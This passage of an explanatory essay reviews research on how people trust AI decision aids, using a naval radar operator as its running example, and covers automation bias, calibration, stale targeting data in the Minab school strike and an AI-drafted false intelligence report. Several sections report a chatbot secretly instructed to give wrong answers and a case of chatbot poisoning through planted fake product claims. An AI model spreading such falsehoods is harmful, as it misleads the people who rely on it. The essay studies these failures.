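Muting the AI was often sensible. The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their interruptions, compared with 20.0% for the humans, and Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment in hindsight, while 73% came too late and 18% came too early. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon in a game of twenty, so those teams lost about half a game's help from a useful AI. (Gor and colleagues also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions early, which is hard to reconcile with 73% being late.) Once a team had muted its AI, it also couldn't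 see when the AI would have been right.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

The largest of these experiments used a task similar to the radar operator's. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

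After most of these judgements, participants received advice and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design implies, the advice differed from the participant's first answer about half the time. Assuming that participants hardly ever changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, they would have changed their answer in a little under half of the disagreements.

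How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity (such as having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming or using AI applications), then combined them. Their model predicted these rates of changing an answer:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
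|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident in what they know. On their account, people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot come closer to the right amount of reliance.

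The rise and fall does appear in their data, but the measure does not fully justify the labels "averse" and "over-reliant", because it counts every change of answer, whether the person abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one. The result at the upper end is also based on fairly few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale that runs to 1, and only 25 people got full marks on the knowledge questions.

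Deferring to the adviser was often reasonable, too. In practice rounds, with no time pressure and a clear view, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely better than guessing. Their decision to defer should have depended on the adviser's quality, but being told that the AI had been through extensive testing raised the rate at which they changed their answers by only 1.7 percentage points. People who got more practice rounds right changed their answers slightly less often, by about one percentage point for each correct round.

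Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier public sample. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Military training is one possible reason, since all cadets study warfighting and working with AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had taken it at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot. Cadets are also not yet officers, so the results may not apply to officers, especially those who have spent a year with one system.

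### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

With a chatbot, people can hand over the reasoning as well as the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested it with seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

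In the first experiment, 121 people in a laboratory worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) on the screen, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

People opened the AI chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer less often when it was wrong (79.8% of the time) than when it was right (92.7%). People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. With the AI available, accuracy was 71.0% on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong.

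People were also more confident with the AI, averaging 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong, so they had little reason to go back and check.

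The second experiment, with 485 people, imposed a 30-second limit on some of them. The third, with 450, paid some of them $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Everyone also answered one question without the AI, for comparison. The last two columns show people who used the chat at least twice:

| Condition | Right without the AI | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
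|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure made people less accurate in every condition, but it did not clearly make them more willing to follow bad advice. In the second experiment, they followed the AI's wrong answers 72.3% of the time with a time limit and 74.6% without one. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude from their combined data that time pressure increased surrender (following a wrong answer) relative to successful correction. Much of that change occurred because people who rejected a wrong answer under time pressure more often failed to find the right one.

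Reward and feedback helped more, raising the rate at which people rejected the AI's wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the AI. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which one worked.

In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer once they had opened the chat. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow one.

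The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much thinking people gave up. The experiments didn't record people's answers before they consulted the AI, and many people would have given the AI's wrong answer anyway. By Schemmer and colleagues' standard, those cases can't count as reliance. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, although it includes questions on which people never opened the chat. The experiments also didn't observe how people thought, so someone who worked through the explanation and was persuaded would count as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer.

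Participants had some reason to trust the chatbot as well. Most people who have used ChatGPT know that it usually gets short puzzles right, and nobody warned the participants that this one had been instructed to mislead them. Their trust may have been reasonable for the ordinary product, though badly wrong for this altered version. The result is no less relevant to the radar operator, because an enemy who sends false signals is also trying to turn a usually reliable aid against her.

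### Why errors were rare in the quiz

Gor and colleagues found far lower rates of both errors in another part of their tournament. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, then gave a final answer. Teams that started with a right answer switched to an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of cases. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one.

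These rates aren't comparable with Shaw and Nave's. Their 79.8% is a share of the wrong answers that people asked for and received. The 1.7% is a share of all cases in which the team was right to begin with, including those where the AIs were right too. The 1.7% also leaves out most of the wrong advice that teams accepted. On the 50.7% of questions where teams had no answer or weren't confident in one, they took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases, so teams took a wrong answer on roughly 13 questions in every 100. None of these count as over-reliance if the team had no right answer to give up, and a team without an answer of its own loses little by accepting a guess.

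The settings differed in other ways that probably matter:

| | Shaw and Nave | Gor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Hard general-knowledge questions |
| People | Laboratory and online participants, alone | Experienced quiz players, mostly in teams |
| Own answer before advice | Not required | Required |
| Advice | One AI, deliberately wrong about half the time | Two AIs of varying quality |
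| Incentive | Small payments for some in the third experiment | Points, and prizes of up to $150 per team |
| Feedback | For some in the third experiment | Throughout the tournament |

Because the quiz teams answered first, they could notice when the AI's answer differed from theirs. Feedback also let them learn which AIs to believe. When the AIs gave different answers, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. This fits what happened when Shaw and Nave added feedback. But the teams also had expertise and colleagues to argue with, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from feedback.

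Teams also did badly in some situations, despite the low averages. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5%. When both AIs agreed on the same wrong answer, teams gave up their own right answers more than 10% of the time. People treated agreement as evidence, which is usually sensible, but two AIs can agree because they share a mistake. The confidence scores would not have helped much, because when humans and AIs disagreed, using the scores to choose between their answers was barely better than chance.

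### How trust spreads between components

An operator who relies on several machines has to decide whether a failure in one is evidence of how reliable the others are. If she distrusts all of them after one fails, researchers call it a pull-down effect. Her trust then lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which can lead her to rely too little on the machines that still work.

Earlier laboratory studies had found that an unreliable machine can reduce people's trust in the reliable ones working alongside it. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues that did not find this effect among 13 experienced US fighter pilots. In each of six simulated missions, a pilot watched four drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and picked one drone to strike a target. Four of the missions included an unreliable drone.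 Dealing with it added to the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable drones.

The pilots' experience may explain this, because they were used to judging each aircraft by its own behaviour. But 13 people are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect, and Lyons asked for replication. Letting one machine's performance affect trust in the others is also not always a mistake. If four drones run the same software, a software fault in one is good evidence about the others, but a damaged sensor is not.

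Trust spreads differently between a machine and the person who uses it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a term's courses with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and the error came to light without AI, when the adviser asked an AI to check, or when an AI stepped in automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

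Participants trusted the adviser less after the adviser's mistake and were less willing to use the adviser again, but they did not trust the AI more for visibly correcting the mistake. Each participant saw only one low-stakes session, so Kim and colleagues can't say whether an AI that caught errors for months would eventually gain trust. Still, the result resembles what happened on the aircraft carrier off Virginia, where an officer blamed the watchstander and his section for a misleading label. So when an aid shows that a radar operator was wrong, her commander may trust her less without becoming more willing to rely on the aid.

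### Pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, varied the accuracy of advice in a more realistic setting. In an F-16 simulator, 28 participants, half of them military pilots, each directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each mission had five tracks, each either a real target or a decoy. A tablet combined the aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score, and participants were meant to attack if the score was above 80%. They could check the score against the individual readings, and they learned afterwards whether they had attacked a real target or correctly dismissed a decoy.

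Every participant flew four missions. According to the paper's text, the recommendations were all good in one mission and all bad in another. In a third, the first three were good and the last two bad, and in a fourth it was the other way round. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with good recommendations and 2.37 in the two that began with bad ones.

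Participants also followed a larger share of the recommendations in missions with better advice, and identified more tracks correctly. So they noticed bad advice and followed it less, but not enough to avoid its effects. It probably helped that they learned the truth about each track during the mission, which real operators often won't.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, because a change in accuracy partway through a mission did not significantly alter trust. If so, an operator would keep trusting an aid for some time after the enemy started to deceive it. But a mission that started with three good recommendations also had a majority of good ones, so its average trust should have been higher even without anchoring. The paper's table of conditions also gives a different order of good and bad recommendations for two missions, which makes the finding harder to interpret.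 Both researchers work for CAE USA, a supplier of training systems, and one of their aims was to validate the trust scale they used.

The trust that participants reported during flight did not significantly predict how well they identified tracks or how often they followed recommendations. Trust reported in a questionnaire after each mission significantly predicted both, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.48. Participants filled in the questionnaire after learning how their decisions had turned out, so the correlations may partly reflect good results raising their trust.

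### Rare failures, real stakes and long use

Experimenters usually make aids fail often so that they have enough errors to study. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. If an aid failed once in 1,000 cases, researchers would need about 100,000 cases to see 100 failures, and even then they could estimate the share that people catch only to within about ten percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn collected about 80,000 judgements with advice, but each person made ten at most, so hardly anyone would have encountered such a failure after a long run of success. Frequent errors also give people a reason to stay alert, so these experiments may underestimate how often people miss rare ones.

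The stakes were also small. Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents and a lottery entry for a right answer, and the West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey, however well they did. Experiments with such small rewards can't show whether real danger would make the radar operator check more carefully or leave her no time to check.

Participants also used the aids only briefly. The cadets typically spent 12 minutes on the survey, and the simulator study took two hours including questionnaires. That is long enough to test whether seeing the machine's answer first makes people cut short their own search, but far too short to test whether months of correct labels make checking seem pointless, which is the part of over-reliance that should worry a navy most.

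## How does data quality change the trust a machine deserves?

How far an operator should trust an aid depends on its data as well as its software. The same program can be right nearly every time on one set of cases and wrong most of the time on another, because the sensors are worse, the records are out of date or threats are rarer. An accuracy figure measured on one set of data may therefore not hold for another.

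Rarity alone can make a large difference. Suppose an aid raises an alert for 95% of threats and for 5% of harmless cases. Over 10,000 cases, it would do this:

| Share of cases that are threats | Threats flagged | False alarms | Alerts that are right | All cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 68% | 95% |
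| 1 in 100 | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16% | 95% |

For a hit rate *h*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a base rate *b*, the calculation is:

share of alerts that are right = *hb* ÷ (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The aid classifies 95% of cases correctly in every row, but an operator who receives an alert should be almost sure of it in the first row and doubt it in the last. An alert in the last row is still useful because it raises the chance of a threat from 1% to 16%. That may justify a second look, but it hardly justifies firing a missile. To make 95% of alerts right when one case in 100 is a threat, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.05% without missing any more threats.

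Developers have reason to test on an even mixture of threats and harmless cases, because a realistic mixture would need thousands of harmless cases to include a useful number of threats. But the result is misleading when quoted to a crew who will meet one threat in every 100 cases.

### Training data and labels

Developers usually train an aid on examples that people have labelled. If nearly all the examples of airliners were recorded in good weather, the aid has had little chance to learn what an airliner looks like in heavy rain. Testing may not expose the gap, because developers often test the aid on examples set aside from the same collection.

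Consistent labelling mistakes are even harder to find. If the people who labelled the recordings always mistook one type of business jet for a patrol aircraft, the aid would learn to do the same, and the test would count its wrong answers as right. Random mistakes instead lower the score of a good aid. If 5% of a test's labels were wrong, a perfect aid would score only 95%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. If two aids differ by a point or two on such a test, it may be unclear which is better.

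Chatbots learn from unlabelled text, but the same problem arises when some of their material is worse than the rest. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 leading AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. Given typical prompts, the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the tools drawing on different media in each language. This is plausible, but ten claims is a small sample. If each tool answered once per claim, the rates would amount to about 36 and 26 false answers out of 110, and chance could produce a gap of that size.

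### Faulty and missing inputs

Even a well-trained aid is limited by its sensor data. The flight-control software on the 737 Max pushed two aircraft into dives because of erroneous sensor readings. An operator could at least question a wrong reading on the screen, but when a sensor misses an object altogether, the screen looks the same as if nothing were there.

An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes an Army report obtained by the Associated Press. The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 am. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their protective gear. The drone hit their command post about 20 minutes later. Radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded. CBS News' *Army investigation defends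 handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* also reports that the drone went undetected. Nobody has reported a role for AI, but any aid that depended on that radar would also have lacked data on the drone.

We can use the aid in the first table to estimate how much a missing input matters. When one case in 100 is a threat and the aid raises no alert, the chance that a threat is present is about 1 in 1,900. If the sensor fails to pick up half of all threats, that chance rises to about 1 in 180, even though the software and the display are unchanged. A missed threat is then about ten times more likely, but the operator can't know that unless someone tells her how much the sensor is missing.

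### Stale records and the Minab school strike

A record that was accurate when written can be wrong by the time someone uses it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

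The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* lists several chances to correct the record. By 2017, satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Reviewers looked at the building again in later years, but nobody updated the database.

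The planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff process possible targets. Preparing a list of proposed targets had once taken staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon has teams that assess the risk to civilians, but none of their members reviewed the Minab site.

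Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some US Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Albergotti's earlier *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which drew on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed people. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

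The claim that the record was stale has better support. Military Times cites CNN's report that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report about an analyst's missed note and systems that did not communicate. These accounts may share anonymous sources, so they are not necessarily independent. As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its own report.

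If the accounts are right, Maven could have worked as designed and still presented the school as a military site. Better software for ranking targets would not have helped, because the correction was in another system. The staff's error would then have concerned what Lee and See call purpose, because the staff trusted Maven to make a check that its maker says it was not meant to make. It's less clear that a slower process would have prevented the strike. People had reviewed the building over several years without correcting the database, though with more time someone might have looked at a recent photograph. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies.

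### Distribution shift

Updating the records does not help if the aid learned from cases unlike those it now handles. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia in X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on these than on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data.

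The share of images showing pneumonia also differed between hospitals, from about 34% at one to about 1% at the others. The researchers found that a model could identify which hospital system an image came from. A model trained on a mixture of these images can therefore score well partly by identifying the hospital, which is no use to a doctor whose patients all come from the same one. A radar aid could similarly score well by identifying the receiver if its developers had recorded every hostile aircraft with one receiver and every airliner with another.

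### Calibrated confidence

An aid would be safer in unfamiliar conditions if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Researchers often measure how far an aid is from calibrated confidence (being right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example) with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

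ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar aid classifies 1,000 tracks in calm conditions and another 1,000 under jamming:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right in calm conditions | Right under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 62% | 45% |
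| 80% | 300 | 79% | 55% |
| 95% | 500 | 94% | 70% |

In calm conditions the error is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.012, so the stated confidence is off by about one percentage point on average. Under jamming the error is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.23, or 23 percentage points. The aid still displays the same confidence, so an operator who learned to trust "95%" in calm conditions gets no warning that the aid is now right only 70% of the time when it displays that figure.

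An aid can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If one track in 100 is hostile, an aid that gives every track a 1% chance of being hostile has an ECE of zero, but it can't help anyone find the hostile one. Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. An aid that always states 80% confidence, but is right on 90% of tracks in calm conditions and 70% under jamming, has an overall ECE of zero if half its tracks come from each condition.

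A change in the base rate is fairly easy to correct for. An alert from the aid in the first table multiplies the odds of a threat by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. If its developers assumed that half of all cases were threats, the aid would give each alert 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. When only one case in 100 is a threat, the odds are 1 to 99 before the alert and 19 to 99 after it, a probability of about 16%. Anyone who knows the new base rate can make this correction without retraining the aid. Jamming is harder to correct for, because it changes the hit and false-alarm rates too, usually by an unknown amount.

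Experiments confirm that a model's confidence becomes less dependable as conditions change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared several methods of estimating a model's uncertainty, partly by testing them on increasingly distorted images. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Adjusting a model's confidence on familiar data did not reliably keep it calibrated on the distorted images. Combining several separately trained models worked best on these images.

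Language models have a similar problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the models struggled to stay calibrated on them. Further training can also worsen calibration on familiar material. GPT-4's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the training that turned it into an assistant (OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

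The gap can be far larger on very hard questions. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level academic questions, the models answered fewer than 15% correctly and had calibration errors above 70% on a related measure. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the organisers admitted only questions that earlier models had failed, and newer models answer many more of them correctly. Still, people who consult a chatbot because a question is too hard for them may be asking the kind of question on which its stated confidence is least reliable.

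### Deliberate falsification

An opponent can choose which cases an aid gets wrong, so the aid's average accuracy may hardly change while it fails on the one case that matters. In March 2026, a Chinese chatbot recommended a nonexistent smart wristband called "Apollo 9", which supposedly had "quantum-entanglement sensors". According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), someone had deliberately published the nonsensical marketing terms online. The chatbot might still have answered thousands of other shopping questions correctly, and a test made up of those questions would not have revealed the problem.

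Confidence scores offer little protection against falsified data. If the false data closely resemble genuine data, the score is unlikely to fall, and a radar aid may give a high score to an identity that an enemy has imitated. A long record of success doesn't help much either, because it comes from data that nobody had falsified, and an enemy might wait until the operators had stopped checking.

### Lost history and the Chinese ship

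People can make allowances for poor data only if they know where the data came from. Space War reported that during Pakistan's conflict with India in 2025, the chatbot Grok misidentified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. The footage was real, but without its date and location it could be mistaken for evidence of a different event.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, similar confusion almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report claimed that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept it.

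Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* recounts the events as CNN's sources described them. An analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

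Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off, and the ship continued its voyage.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. If officers had seen the chatbot's answer in a chat window, they could have asked what it was based on. Instead they received a document that The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes as formatted like any other, and they treated it as accurate. A standard format normally implies that an analyst has weighed the sources, but this document contained a chatbot's guess. On the aircraft carrier off Virginia, a worst-case label had likewise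 become a definite report.

CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had made an error, or which checks the report went through, as TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes. The public therefore can't tell whether the chatbot misread good intelligence or repeated an existing error. The story depends on four anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, and the Pentagon did not comment.

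The coverage also shows how easily details change when people repackage a report. CNN's "components" of a nuclear weapons programme became "nuclear arms on board" in TechRadar's headline. A reader who found the story in five newspapers might think five newsrooms had confirmed it, when all five were repeating CNN.

CNN's sources said similar mistakes had happened before. Some said AI puts pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and that younger analysts may be quicker to trust the tools. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count of such errors. The sources also said the US government has no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

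### Whether people notice poor data

People seem to adjust their trust in an aid when they learn about its data. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, gave 430 people a prototype classification system and varied the quality of the labels on its training data. People who saw well-labelled data considered the data more credible and therefore trusted the system more. But good labelling did not increase trust when the system then made racially biased predictions, so visible mistakes affected trust more than the quality of the labels did. The experiment measured trust as an attitude, so it does not show how much participants would have changed their behaviour.

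People are worse at finding flaws in data by themselves. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Sundar and colleagues showed participants examples from the training data of a system that recognises facial expressions. In some versions, most of the happy faces were white and most of the sad faces were Black, which could teach the system to associate race with emotion. Most participants did not notice this pattern. They were more likely to notice bias once they saw the system misclassify people.

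A general assurance of quality may not change people's behaviour much, as Horowitz and Kahn found when they told participants that an AI had been extensively tested. They did not say what data the testers had used, so participants had little basis for deciding when to follow the AI's advice.

The radar operator is in a harder position than the participants in these experiments. She never sees the training data, and she may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a track was hostile. She has to rely on someone else to tell her, before she acts on the label, that the library is six months old or that a receiver has failed.

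## What happens to human work when a machine takes over part of it?

When a machine takes over part of a job, the people who did that job usually get different work, and sometimes more of it. Before her console had an aid, the radar operator identified every track herself. Now she monitors the aid's labels, reviews some of them, works on the tracks the aid can't identify, and has to take over the whole job if the aid fails. This work still depends on her skill at identifying tracks, but she gets less practice at it.

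### Fewer tracks, more work

In an invented example, an operator handles 60 tracks an hour at one minute each. An aid then settles 80% of tracks alone and refers the rest to her. Because the navy can now process more data, it connects more sensors, and the volume triples to 180 tracks an hour. The aid settles 144 and refers 36, which take her two minutes each, so she now has 72 minutes of work in every hour.

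She may be working as fast as before, because the aid now handles the easy tracks and leaves her the hard ones. If the easy 80% used to take her 45 seconds each and the hard 20% took two minutes, her average was one minute (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1). With only the hard tracks left, it rises to two minutes.

Her workload also depends on how many of the settled tracks she checks:

minutes of work per hour = (tracks referred × minutes per referral) + (settled tracks checked × minutes per check)

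| Situation | Tracks per hour | Referred to her | Settled tracks she checks, at 30 seconds each | Minutes of work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60 | – | – | 60 |
| Aid, same volume | 60 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Aid, triple volume | 180 | 36 | 0 | 72 |
| Aid, triple volume, one settled track in four checked | 180 | 36 | 36 | 90 |

If she checks no labels, she can keep up with 150 tracks an hour, two and a half times as many as before, but the volume has grown faster than her capacity. At 180 tracks an hour, the aid would have to settle more than 83% of them for her to finish the referrals within the hour, and she would still have no time to check any labels.

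Organisations can choose how much work to process, but they often buy an aid to process more, and US forces used Maven this way in Iran.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation can leave people with the hardest parts of a job while removing the practice those parts require. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial process plants. Designers there often saw operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them, but still left them the tasks that no one had worked out how to automate. The operators ended up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them.

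One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a machine may overshoot like a beginner. She will then struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from her own correction. Because she takes over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but she is unlikely to have either.

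An operator's knowledge of the process also fades when a machine takes over control. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching without practice can't replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

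Even an operator who has kept her skills needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. If the radar operator's aid fails, she has to take over 144 tracks an hour that she hasn't been following. She can read their current speed and height, but she may not know which one turned towards the ship ten minutes ago.

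Monitoring the machine is difficult too. The plant's owners installed it because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, yet they ask an operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the machine's calculations in real time, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

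Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched to manual control. She connected this with the importance people attach to their skills, although it looks like distrust of the automation. Monitoring is boring work with a lot of responsibility, and an operator who keeps practising manual control at least knows that she can take over. Demonstrating the automation's reliability might therefore not have addressed the operators' reason for switching.

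She concluded that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training, which could reduce the savings on staff that buyers expect.

The paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a few studies and examples, and it doesn't measure how quickly skills fade or how often people fail to take over. Its argument matters less where a process can stop cheaply, because Bainbridge accepted that such a process should shut down automatically. It matters more for an aircraft in flight or a warship under attack, which can't simply shut down.

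### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on patrol could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this with a clock that had a blank face and a single pointer. The pointer moved one small step every second, but 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps. Watchers had to report each double jump over a two-hour watch.

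In the results Mackworth published in 1948, people missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly, to about 28% in the last half hour, so most of the decline in detection came early.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to claim that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Mackworth's clock experiment doesn't support so strict a limit, since watchers still caught more than 70% of the clock's double jumps at the end of two hours. But those jumps came 24 times an hour. A good aid might make only one serious error a week, and we can't assume that people would catch 70% of those.

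An alarm can take over some of the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. The traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge also pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

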